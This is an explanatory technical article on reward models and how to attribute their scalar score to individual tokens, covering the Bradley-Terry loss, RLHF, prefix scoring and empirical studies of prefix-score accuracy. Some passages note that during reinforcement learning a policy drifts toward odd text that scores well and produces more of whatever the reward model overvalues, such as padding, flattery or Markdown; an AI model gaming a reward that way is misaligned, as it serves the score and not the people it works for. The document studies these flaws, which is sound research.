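# Per-token reward attribution in reward models

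## Reward models and the single score they are trained to give

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score representing how much people would prefer that response. Companies that build chat assistants use reward models in training. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Per-token reward attribution is the attempt to divide the score among the response's tokens, the small pieces of text that make it up, so that researchers can see which parts raised or lowered it. How far this is possible depends on how the reward model produces the score.

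### Tokens and causal transformers

Language models work on tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. A hundred words of English is roughly 130 tokens. Models also use special tokens that users never see, such as the end token, which marks a response as finished.

Most current language models are causal transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, each position draws in information from other positions. "Causal" means that a position can use only itself and earlier positions, so position 50 can use positions 1 to 50. The list that the last layer produces at each position, called the hidden state, therefore depends only on the text up to that position. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of two openly available reward models that Nadaf (2026) examined layer by layer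 in *reward-lens*, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

In a model that generates text, the last operation converts the hidden state into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to pick the next token. A reward model doesn't need this operation because it doesn't generate text.

### From preference pairs to a scalar head

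Developers have no formula for a good answer, so they ask people to compare responses. A labeler reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. This produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (the winner) and a rejected response y_l (the loser). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gathered 64,832 such comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues that introduced InstructGPT, sped up the work by having labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

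These labels are opinions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating them like the answer key of a mathematics dataset, because reasonable people may disagree and a labeler may reward a confident wrong answer. The labelers hired by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In many newer datasets, a language model does some or all of the labeling, which is cheaper, but the labels are still opinions.

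The label on a preference pair covers the whole response. This matters for attribution because the label is the same whether the labeler disliked one false sentence near the end or the tone throughout.

To build the reward model, developers start from a language model that they have already fine-tuned, remove the vocabulary output and put a scalar head in its place. The head consists of a list of weights w, as long as the hidden state h, and a constant b. It computes

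r = w·h + b,

which means: multiply each number in h by the matching weight, add up the products, then add b. With a toy hidden state of three numbers, h = (2, 1, 1), weights w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = 0, the result is 1 − 1 + 2 = 2.0. A second response with h = (1, 2, 1) gets 0.5 − 2 + 2 = 0.5. Stiennon and colleagues gave the head random starting weights, so at the outset its output had nothing to do with quality, and whatever it came to measure it learned from the pairs.

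The transformer has a hidden state at every position, and the last one is usually fed to the head because, in a causal transformer, only the final position has access to the complete response. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook, includes sample code for a standard reward model that selects the hidden state at the last non-padding token, normally the end token. The head's output at that position is the final reward.

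A single head on a causal transformer is still the standard design, but there are others. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which output only a number, from generative ones, which also write a critique. Some models have several heads. ArmoRM, the other model in Nadaf's study, scores 19 objectives and combines the scores according to the prompt.

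### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A reward model is used to train another model. Ouyang and colleagues describe a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with three stages. First they fine-tuned a language model on answers that labelers had written. Then they collected rankings of the model's outputs and trained a reward model on them. In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, wrote answers to new prompts, and the reward model scored each answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changed the policy to raise the scores.

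Left to itself, this last stage tends to drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Both OpenAI teams therefore subtracted a penalty. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues use, the policy maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets how strict the penalty is. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the sort of text on which the reward model learned its scores.

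The method works, at least as judged by labelers, who preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The reward is sparse, though. The policy makes a separate choice at every token, but Stiennon and colleagues note that their reward model scores only entire summaries, so the policy receives one number at the end for all of its choices together.

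*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two related methods now used alongside RLHF. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a mathematical answer or a piece of code. In learning from rubrics, a language model grades a response against explicit criteria, and the grades add up to a reward. A learned preference score is most useful where no answer key exists, though rubrics are an alternative there. Developers also use reward models outside reinforcement learning, for instance to pick the best of many sampled answers or to filter training data.

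### The Bradley-Terry loss

Training needs a loss, a quantity to push down. The usual one comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert's derivation writes each strength as e^r, so that r can be any number, and divides through by the numerator. The probability becomes

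1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward model should give high probability to the choices that labelers made, so for each pair training minimises

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The two toy responses have scores of 2.0 and 0.5, a difference of 1.5. Since σ(1.5) is about 0.82, the model predicts an 82% chance that a labeler prefers the first response. If the labeler does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeler prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.18, or about 1.70. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability of the labeler's actual choice. That is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it most.

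Ouyang and colleagues point out that the difference between two responses' scores is the log odds that a human labeler will prefer one to the other. A gap of 1.5 means odds of e^1.5, about 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 82%. Doubling both scores widens the gap to 3.0 and raises the probability to about 95%.

Sliding the scale changes nothing. Add 10 to both scores and they become 12.0 and 10.5, the gap is still 1.5, and the loss is still 0.20. The amount may even differ from prompt to prompt. Let f(x) be any function of the prompt alone, and add it to every score:

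[r(x, y_w) + f(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + f(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

The term f(x) cancels out of the loss. The constant b in the scalar head cancels in the same way, so the pairs give it no training signal. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions lead to the same best policy under the penalised objective. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

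So only score differences between responses to the same prompt have meaning. Scoring a poem 3.0 and an answer about taxes 1.0 does not show that the poem is better, and a negative score does not mean a response is bad. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished model's scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. But this shift applies the same constant to the whole dataset, so each prompt keeps the arbitrary offset it got from training.

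This reward model is an ordinary one because its loss uses only the score at the last token of each complete response.

### Why one number is hard to audit

Suppose a reward model gives one response a score of 2.0 and another 0.5. The higher-scoring response is longer, gets a date right, opens warmly and agrees with the user. The two scores show which response the model favours, but not which of these features accounts for the extra 1.5. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem.

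This matters more because reward models also respond to things people don't care about. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer with a short correct one (about 170 words) and a padded correct one (about 480 words). A model that tracked only correctness would pick the correct answer equally often in both comparisons, but none of the five did. The oldest favoured padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a bias towards length, had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

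A stock phrase can have a similar effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. They also tested for flattery, using only questions that a given reward model got right on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Writing style had a weaker influence. Scores correlated with how closely a text resembled the output of particular language models, at around 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some individual ones.

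A response's layout can change its reward score. *SteerRM* (2026) studies pairs of responses with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain text, that receive different rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models have also overvalued redundant whitespace and invented supporting details.

Most of the tests by Fein and colleagues use questions with checkable answers, which makes the results easier to interpret. On an open-ended request, it's much harder to tell whether a long answer scored well because it was thorough or because it was long, and length may be a good reason for a labeler to prefer it.

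Part of the problem is that surface cues in preference data can predict the label. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the preference pairs of RewardBench 2 for such cues, without using a reward model, and found that apologetic refusals strongly predicted the label among safety questions, as did Markdown headers among factual ones. A reward model can lower its loss by learning these cues. It can also inherit some from the language model it was built from, a risk that *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that reward models can reproduce undesirable tendencies in the labels without making clear what drives them. During reinforcement learning, the policy then learns to produce more of whatever the score overvalues.

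One way to investigate is to edit the response and score it again. He and colleagues have a language model propose reasons why one response outscored another, such as a particular behaviour that the winner shows and the loser lacks. A rewriter then adds the behaviour to the loser and removes it from the winner, and the reason passes only if the first score rises and the second falls. Reasons from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, passed both checks 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. After training on the outcomes of such checks, the best explainer reached 48%. That is a real gain, but more than half of its plausible explanations still failed, and every check costs two rewrites. (Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, avoid some of the guessing but usually need labels for every step.)

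A running score attributes reward to individual tokens with less computation. Since a causal transformer has a hidden state at every position, the same scalar head can return a score after each token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) writes the final reward as the sum of the changes in this score from one token to the next. A sharp drop would then show where a response went wrong, but only if the intermediate scores are meaningful, and standard training uses only the final one.

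## How to read a score at every token

An ordinary reward model can produce a running score without retraining. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the model's existing scalar head at every position of the response and subtracts each score from the next. These differences can be computed whether or not the intermediate scores are meaningful.

### The procedure

The first step is to format the prompt and response with the reward model's own chat template, the fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. The model learned its scores on text in this format, and a different format can shift all of them. After that, the whole text goes through the transformer once:

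```
text   = chat_template(prompt, response)    # adds role markers and the end token
ids    = tokenize(text)
start  = number of tokens before the response

hidden = transformer(ids)                   # one pass, one vector per position
scores = [dot(w, h) + b for h in hidden]    # the existing scalar head

base   = scores[start - 1]                  # prompt-only score
prefix = scores[start:]                     # one score per response token

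increments = [prefix[0] - base]
for k in 1 .. length(prefix) - 1:
    increments.append(prefix[k] - prefix[k-1])
```

The first three lines are easy to get wrong. Many templates already contain the special token that marks the start of a text, and the tokenizer may add a second. One can find `start` by formatting the prompt alone, with the markers that open the assistant's turn, and counting the tokens. But some templates produce slightly different text when the response is missing, so it's worth checking that these tokens match the beginning of `ids`.

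### Why one pass is enough

In a causal transformer, the score at position k of the full text is the score the model would give if the text stopped at k. Before the first layer, each position holds a vector that depends only on its own token and place, so a run on the full text and a run on its first k tokens agree at positions 1 to k.

Now suppose they agree after some layer. In the next layer, the causal mask gives later positions a weight of zero, so position j combines information from positions 1 to j only. For any j up to k, those inputs are the same in both runs, and so is the result. The agreement carries through to the last layer, where the head receives identical hidden states and returns identical scores. (This assumes that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is off.)

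With a 100-token prompt and a 400-token response, one pass over the full text processes 500 tokens. Running the model separately on each of the 400 prefixes would mean processing 120,200 tokens to get the same scores.

Bidirectional models don't allow this shortcut. DeBERTa, a transformer some developers have built reward models on, has no causal mask, so every position draws on the whole text. In the complete response "It is Rome", the hidden state at "It" already contains information about "Rome". A second obstacle is that such models usually have their head at the first position. *Pooling Models*, a page in the documentation for vLLM, a popular open-source library for running language models, gives the first position as the default for bidirectional models and the last for causal ones.

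A bidirectional model can still score prefixes, but each prefix needs its own forward pass. The tokenizer also tends to add a separator after the text, which makes a truncated response look finished.

### Increments and their sum

Let s₀ be the prompt-only score, s_k the prefix score after token k, and s_n the final reward of a response with n tokens, including the end token. The increment at token k is

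d_k = s_k − s_(k−1).

Adding up all the increments gives

d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n = (s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_n − s_(n−1)) = s_n − s₀.

Every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

Take the prompt "What is the capital of Italy?" and the response "It is Rome". The scores below are invented:

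| Text so far | Prefix score | Increment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −1.0 | |
| It | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| It is | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| It is Rome | 2.3 | +3.8 |
| It is Rome, with the end token | 3.1 | +0.8 |

The increments add up to 4.1, the final reward of 3.1 minus the prompt-only score of −1.0. Most of the rise comes at "Rome". Nikulkov plots real scores for the same question and answer, from a model he trained to give meaningful intermediate scores. Those scores also fall during the opening words and climb steeply once the answer appears. In the invented table, the score also rises at the end token, which adds no new content, and real models' scores often jump there too.

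The sum is not evidence that the increments are right, because the proof does not depend on the model. It would hold even if the scores at "It" and "It is" were random numbers. If the score at "It is" had been 50, the increments at "It is" and "Rome" would have been 51.6 and −47.7, and the total would still be 4.1.

### The score before the first token

The first token's increment is the score after that token minus a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects how much credit the token gets. One option is the prompt-only score, as in the table. In the proof by Li and colleagues, the token rewards sum to the final reward minus this score. In their example, a response about Walt Disney scores 0.8 and its token rewards sum to the full 0.8, which is exact only if the prompt-only score is zero.

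Nikulkov makes that assumption explicitly and sets the score of an empty response to 0. The increments then sum to the final reward, but the first token's increment becomes its whole prefix score. In the example, "It" would get −1.6 instead of −0.6.

A baseline of zero is a poor choice for attribution because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If the constant b in the scalar head were 10 higher, every score in the table would rise by 10. With a baseline of zero, the increment for "It" would then change from −1.6 to +8.4 for reasons unrelated to the word. With the prompt-only score as the baseline, every increment would stay the same.

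The prompt-only score can be unreliable because the model computes it at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and training on complete responses never uses the score at that position. An odd value there directly affects the first increment. To avoid this, a reader can leave out that increment and measure later changes from the first token's score. Nikulkov does something similar when he scores mathematical solutions step by step. He measures the first step from the score at its own first token, and each later step from the score at the end of the previous one.

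### Bare and closed prefixes

The procedure so far scores bare prefixes, which stop after token k with no sign of whether the response will continue. A closed prefix has the end token added, so the model scores the text as a finished response. The two scores can differ a great deal. For example, "Rome, also known as" is a normal point on the way to "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", but as a finished answer it breaks off mid-sentence, so a low score would be reasonable.

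Bare prefixes are suited to following the score through a response as it was written. Closed prefixes are better for finding out how the model would score a shorter answer, for instance to check whether the last paragraph raises the score. Their scores also come from an end token, the position that training used. But cutting a response at every token produces many broken sentences, which may be rare in the training data, so closed prefixes are easiest to interpret at the ends of sentences or paragraphs.

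The telescoping sum also works for closed prefixes, except that the end token no longer has its own increment, since it's present in every score. Suppose the closed scores for the example, again invented, are −5.0 for an empty response, −4.2 for "It", −4.4 for "It is" and 3.1 for "It is Rome". The last score has to be 3.1 because that closed prefix is the complete response. The increments are +0.8, −0.2 and +7.5, which sum to 8.1, or 3.1 minus −5.0.

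Scoring closed prefixes takes more computation. The end token that closes prefix 3 doesn't belong in prefix 4, so a single ordinary pass can't score them all. Running each prefix from scratch would mean processing the 120,000 tokens from the earlier example, but caching avoids most of that work. In every attention layer, each position produces two vectors, a key and a value, which later positions use to draw information from it. In a causal model these vectors don't change when more text follows, so software can store them. To close prefix k, the software processes only the end token, which attends to the stored vectors of the prompt and the first k response tokens. It then reads the score and discards the end token. For the 100-token prompt and 400-token response, this means processing about 900 tokens, 500 in the main pass and up to 400 end tokens. If the template closes a turn with more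 than one token, each prefix needs all of them.

Caching also makes it practical to use a reward model while text is being generated. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023), a small causal reward model scores k candidate next tokens at each of m steps, and the generator then favours the high-scoring ones. Reprocessing the text for each candidate would mean processing on the order of km² tokens. Caching reduces this to km, though the stored vectors take up GPU memory that grows with k. With GPT-2 Small as the reward model and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as the generator, the method added only about 3% to the computation needed for generation. Scoring a prefix by adding an end token is the simplest case, with that token as the only candidate.

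### Template tokens, split words and sentences

The final reward is the score at the position the developers chose, which isn't always the end-of-turn token. Some templates put a newline after that token, and code that selects the last non-padding token then reads the score at the newline. The increments add up to the reported reward only if the trajectory runs to the same position. Crediting the newline's increment to the response's content would be misleading, so the closing tokens are best shown as a separate group.

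Tokens often don't match words. A tokenizer may split an unusual name into three pieces, and the model may not be able to recognise the name until the last of them. The fix is to add up the increments within the word. For a group of tokens from i to j, the sum is

d_i + … + d_j = s_j − s_(i−1),

which is the score after the group minus the score before it. The scores inside the group cancel.

When someone scores prefixes in separate passes, as a bidirectional model requires, cutting the text in the middle of a word and tokenizing it again can produce different tokens from those in the original response. Cutting the list of token IDs instead avoids this.

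The same sum works for sentences, paragraphs and steps of a solution. Nikulkov suggests such groupings because single-token changes may be too noisy to use as rewards. Grouping removes the fluctuations inside a sentence, but the sentence's total then depends entirely on the scores at its two boundaries. If the score jumps at every full stop, the total depends on whether the full stop is included. It makes sense to end every group on the same kind of token and to check whether moving the boundary by one token changes the results.

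Long sentences have more room to gain or lose reward than short ones. Dividing a sentence's change in reward by its number of tokens gives a rate per token, but the rates no longer add up to the final reward. Nikulkov tried this division with one rival model when classifying steps as correct or wrong, and it performed poorly.

### Rounding errors

When two scores are nearly equal, rounding error can make up much of the difference between them. Large models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with roughly two to three significant digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.016 apart between 2 and 4, and 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. If a model's scores are around 20, an increment of 0.05 can show up as either 0 or 0.125. Computing the head in 32-bit precision reduces the rounding error added at that step, but the hidden states still carry rounding errors from earlier layers.

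Because of rounding, a prefix's score when run alone only approximately equals the score at the same token in the full run. The hardware may add numbers in a different order when the text has a different length or shares a batch with other texts. One can check the size of the error by running a few prefixes separately and comparing their scores with those from the full run. The largest difference is a rough threshold below which an increment can't be distinguished from noise. A very large difference usually comes from a mistake, such as padding in the wrong place or using a model that isn't causal.

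### Software support

In Hugging Face Transformers, the standard classes for sequence classification return only the score from the last position. To get a score at every token, the user has to call the transformer and the head separately, as in the pseudocode.

vLLM has a built-in option. vLLM's *Reward Usages* distinguishes two tasks: `classify`, which gives one score for the whole text, and `token_classify`, which gives one for every token. Ordinary reward models such as Skywork-Reward-V2 appear under the first task. They can also perform the second, but since version 0.21 the user has to select it when loading the model. According to vLLM's *Token Classification Usages*, the setting is `PoolerConfig(task="token_classify")`. The output has one row per token of the input, as a comment in vLLM's *token classify* sample code indicates, so the user still has to remove the prompt's rows.

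By default, vLLM also passes classification scores through a sigmoid or a softmax, depending on the number of labels. This default matters more for attribution because it changes the size of the increments. A sigmoid (the logistic function σ) would turn the 2.3 and 3.1 in the table into 0.91 and 0.96, shrinking the increment from 0.8 to about 0.05. Setting `use_activation=False` returns the raw scores.

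vLLM's documentation also lists a few "token reward models", including InternLM2-reward and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, for which `token_classify` is the normal task. The name describes the output format and doesn't imply that anyone trained the early scores to be meaningful. For process reward models, vLLM can return scores only at the markers that separate steps.

The offline examples in vLLM's *Reward* give the model plain fragments such as "The capital of France is", without a chat template, so anyone adapting them to study a real response has to format it first. Older scripts may use `LLM.reward`, which vLLM has deprecated and plans to remove in version 0.23. The developers say they support reward models mainly for convenience and don't promise better speed than Transformers, so the choice of library makes little difference for a few hundred responses.

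### Displaying the scores

The most direct display is a line graph with tokens along the bottom and prefix scores up the side. It is more useful when it shows two responses to the same prompt. Both lines start from the same prompt-only score, and if the responses open with the same words, the lines coincide until the first token that differs.

Suppose the second response is "Milan", with invented scores of −2.0 after the word and −3.0 after the end token. Its increments are −1.0 and −1.0, which sum to −2.0. The increments for "It is Rome" sum to 4.1, so the totals differ by 6.1. The final rewards, 3.1 and −3.0, differ by the same amount because the prompt-only score is the same for both responses and cancels. The increments therefore account for the whole gap between the final rewards.

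Responses of very different lengths are harder to compare by eye. Plotting scores against the percentage of the response completed makes both lines the same width, but a single word in a short answer may then line up with a whole paragraph in a long one.

In *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a different reference point. They subtract the average prefix score of one response from each prefix score of the other, then apply a sigmoid. They do this during training because sigmoids of raw scores are often close to 0 or 1, where differences are hard to see. The drawback for a graph is that each line shifts by a different amount. The "Milan" scores average −2.5, so the end of the "It is Rome" line moves from 3.1 to 5.6. The "It is Rome" scores average about 0.6, so the end of the "Milan" line moves from −3.0 to about −3.6. The gap grows from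 6.1 to about 9.2 even before the sigmoid. Subtracting the shared prompt-only score from both lines leaves the gap unchanged.

Colour is an alternative when the wording matters more than the exact numbers. An early example comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained verifiers, models that estimate the probability that a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and each solution was labelled by whether it reached the right final answer. The verifier had a small scalar head and learned to predict this label after every token. It learned more slowly at first than a version that made one prediction at the end, but it eventually chose better solutions and was less prone to overfitting.

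Cobbe and colleagues coloured the background of each token by the verifier's score, with green for high and red for low. They present five hand-picked solutions. In one correct solution, the verifier starts out unsure and gradually becomes more confident. They suspect this is because so many of the solutions in its training data were wrong. Another solution starts well but then gives a total of $64 where the correct sum is $88, and the verifier eventually rejects it.

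The other examples show why a red passage isn't proof of an error. The verifier gives one correct solution a low score, possibly because the problem mentions both "4 times" and "4 potatoes". Another solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning and also gets a low score. That score counts as a mistake under the training labels, though the authors consider it right.

Each token's colour represents the prefix score, which is the score of the solution up to that point. A harmless sentence after a mistake can be red because the mistake is still in the prefix. Colouring the increments instead would highlight the tokens where the score changes. Either display is easy to produce for an ordinary reward model, but Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier's score at every token, and ordinary reward models aren't trained that way.

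## What training on complete responses leaves undetermined

The training loss of an ordinary reward model contains only final rewards, so it does not directly constrain prefix scores. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this observation as a theorem and examines its implications for methods that rely on prefix scores.

### The theorem

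Their Theorem 1 concerns a reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses. Such a model may assign any real number to a partial response:

r(x, y₁…y_k) = v for k < n,

where n is the length of the complete response and v can be a different number for every prompt and prefix.

In the proof, Rashid and colleagues give every token a reward and require the rewards up to position k to add up to the prefix score at k. Training determines only the total for the complete response, so a response of n tokens has n unknown rewards and one equation. The first n − 1 rewards can take any values, provided the last one makes up the difference.

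In the invented example from the previous section, "It is Rome" had prefix scores of −1.6, −1.5 and 2.3, then a final reward of 3.1 at the end token. A second model could output 40, −7 and 0 for the same prefixes and still give a final reward of 3.1. If the two models agree on all final rewards, they have the same loss. Training would never correct the 40, because changing that number alone doesn't change the loss.

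Training leaves the score at the last token of a prefix undetermined even when the same text is a complete response elsewhere in the data. "It is Rome" is a full answer and also the start of "It is Rome, of course". The model scores the full answer at its end token, and the longer answer has a comma in that position, so the loss doesn't constrain the score at "Rome" in either. Closed prefixes are a partial exception. They have the same form as complete responses, so the loss applies to any that occur in the training data, but few responses there are likely to stop at "It is".

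Each prompt has an arbitrary score offset, which cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt. Prefix scores can also each be off by a different amount, so the loss does not guarantee a valid comparison even between two prefixes of responses to the same prompt.

Rashid and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an extreme case, a model that outputs zero at every token until the last, where it outputs the correct final reward. This model ranks complete responses perfectly, but its increments assign the whole reward to the last token.

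### Why the theorem doesn't settle the matter

The theorem describes what the loss permits, assuming that each prefix score can take any value independently of the others. But a real network computes all the scores with the same weights. The same layers produce the hidden states at "Rome" and at the end token, and the same head converts both states to scores. An update that raises the final rewards of good answers will therefore usually change their prefix scores too.

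Training also affects earlier positions indirectly, because the end token draws information from them through attention. It adjusts their hidden states to be useful to the end token, but this doesn't ensure that the reward head would produce a meaningful score from them directly. For example, a position could clearly encode a factual error in a form that only later layers at the end token convert into a lower score.

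So a trained model could behave like the extreme case, or its prefix scores could track quality fairly well. Finding out takes measurements.

### Measurements on ordinary reward models

Rashid and colleagues ran a small test with human judges on 40 pairs of Reddit summaries, divided into four groups of ten. In three groups, they cut the summaries off at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, and in the fourth they left them whole. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair, and the researchers compared these choices with the reward model's ranking. Excluding ties, the model agreed with the people 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the three groups of partial summaries, and 80% of the time on complete ones. This pattern fits the theorem, but each group had at most ten pairs, so the rates are very uncertain. For example, 8 agreements out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere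 from about 44% to 97%.

In a much larger test, Nikulkov trained seven ordinary reward models on nine tenths of a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. For each test pair, he checked whether the preferred response scored higher at the final token and whether it already scored higher halfway through. He also measured the average squared increment. The last column below gives its square root, which is roughly the size of a typical change in score from one token to the next.

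| Base model | Accuracy at final token | Accuracy halfway | Typical change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 3.0 |

For five of the seven models, the score halfway through a response is about as accurate as a coin toss. The Llama model's score also typically moves 3 points at a single token. Between two complete responses, a 3-point gap means odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring one.

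A lack of information in the first halves can't explain these results. When Nikulkov retrained the same base models to make their early scores meaningful, the best of them chose correctly from the first half 88.9% of the time.

The two largest models do better than chance. With roughly 8,000 test pairs, the sampling error is about half a percentage point, so luck doesn't explain a score of 60.1%. Larger models may have more informative prefix scores even without special training, but two models are weak evidence, and Nikulkov also used smaller batches for them. Differences of a point or two mean little, since the same Llama baseline scores 51.1% in his main results and 53.4% in a later set of experiments.

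Other training data give similar results. Nikulkov trained ordinary reward models on three datasets and tested each model on all three. Accuracy ranged from 48.9% to 53.8% halfway through a response and from 58.1% to 92.6% on complete responses. Models that rank complete responses well therefore aren't noticeably better halfway through.

Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, sampled responses of up to 192 tokens to a single prompt and scored them with a causal reward model of 7 billion parameters. The score one third of the way through each response barely correlated with its final reward. This is direct evidence about how well partial scores rank responses to the same prompt, but it comes from only one prompt.

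Qiu and colleagues also tracked scores sentence by sentence with a different reward model, and they print two examples in full. In an answer about statistical variance, the score fell by 6.13 at "To estimate the variance of a variable, you can use the following formula:" and rose by 4.12 two lines later, where the answer began to explain the symbols. They suggest that the answer introduced the formula too abruptly. The score may instead have fallen because the text up to the colon introduces a formula but doesn't yet include it. Neither explanation fits every case, since the score rose by 3.05 at the bare word "Example:" in an answer about Python.

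The largest gain in both examples comes on the final sentence, which the length limit cut off. In the Python answer, "A set is an unordered collection" gained 3.71, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to a concise definition. But they chose these responses for having the highest final rewards among many samples. That selection favours responses whose reward happened to rise at the end, so the gain may have little to do with the definition.

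Two other papers report much better prefix scores. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaSearch, which writes a response in blocks and scores it after each one. Its usual settings for this task are blocks of 32 tokens and a limit of 128 tokens. On 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the Pearson correlation between the partial score and the final reward rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. The scorer is a DeBERTa model of about 300 million parameters trained on human preferences without step labels, although the paper calls it a process reward model.

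Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, argue that the location of the cut matters most. Their method, CARDS, watches how uncertain the language model is about its next token. It measures this with the entropy,

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v),

where π(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. H is close to zero when one token is almost certain and large when many are plausible. Language models tend to be confident in the middle of a unit of meaning and uncertain at the start of a new one, so CARDS ends a segment just before a token whose entropy exceeds a threshold. (It also ends segments that reach a maximum length, such as 32 tokens.)

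Using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and HH-RLHF, Li and colleagues found that scores at these cuts correlated strongly with final rewards and came closer than two alternatives to the accuracy of full-response scores. They conclude that ordinary reward models remain accurate on semantically complete segments.

### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in several ways at once, and none of them varies these factors one at a time. The explanations below are therefore inferences from the studies' designs.

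A high correlation between a prefix's score and the final reward is less impressive when the prefix contains most of the response, because the two scored texts are then mostly the same. As a benchmark, suppose every token changes the score by an independent random amount of the same typical size. The correlation between the score after a fraction f of the tokens and the final reward would then be √f, which is 0.5 after one quarter of the response and 0.87 after three quarters.

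The first and third AdaSearch blocks end one quarter and three quarters of the way through a full-length response. The reported correlation is 0.51 at the first point, which matches the benchmark, and 0.97 at the second, which exceeds it. Short responses may explain some of the excess, because a response that ends within 96 tokens is already complete by the end of the third block, so its partial score is its final reward.

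Coverage helps explain the rise between blocks, but not the disagreement between studies. At one third of the length, the benchmark correlation is 0.58, but Qiu and colleagues found almost no correlation. At half the length, the benchmark is 0.71. If scores are normally distributed, the halfway ranking of two responses would then match the final ranking 75% of the time. Most of Nikulkov's models are far below that rate.

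Some prompts get high scores whatever the answer, partly because of the arbitrary per-prompt offset. If this offset also appears in the prefix scores, prefix and final scores can correlate strongly across prompts even when the model can't rank two half-finished answers to the same prompt.

For example, suppose the offset has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, and the partial score and the final reward each add independent variation with a standard deviation of 1. Each then has a total variance of 5, of which the offset contributes 4, so their correlation is 0.8 across prompts but zero within any one prompt.

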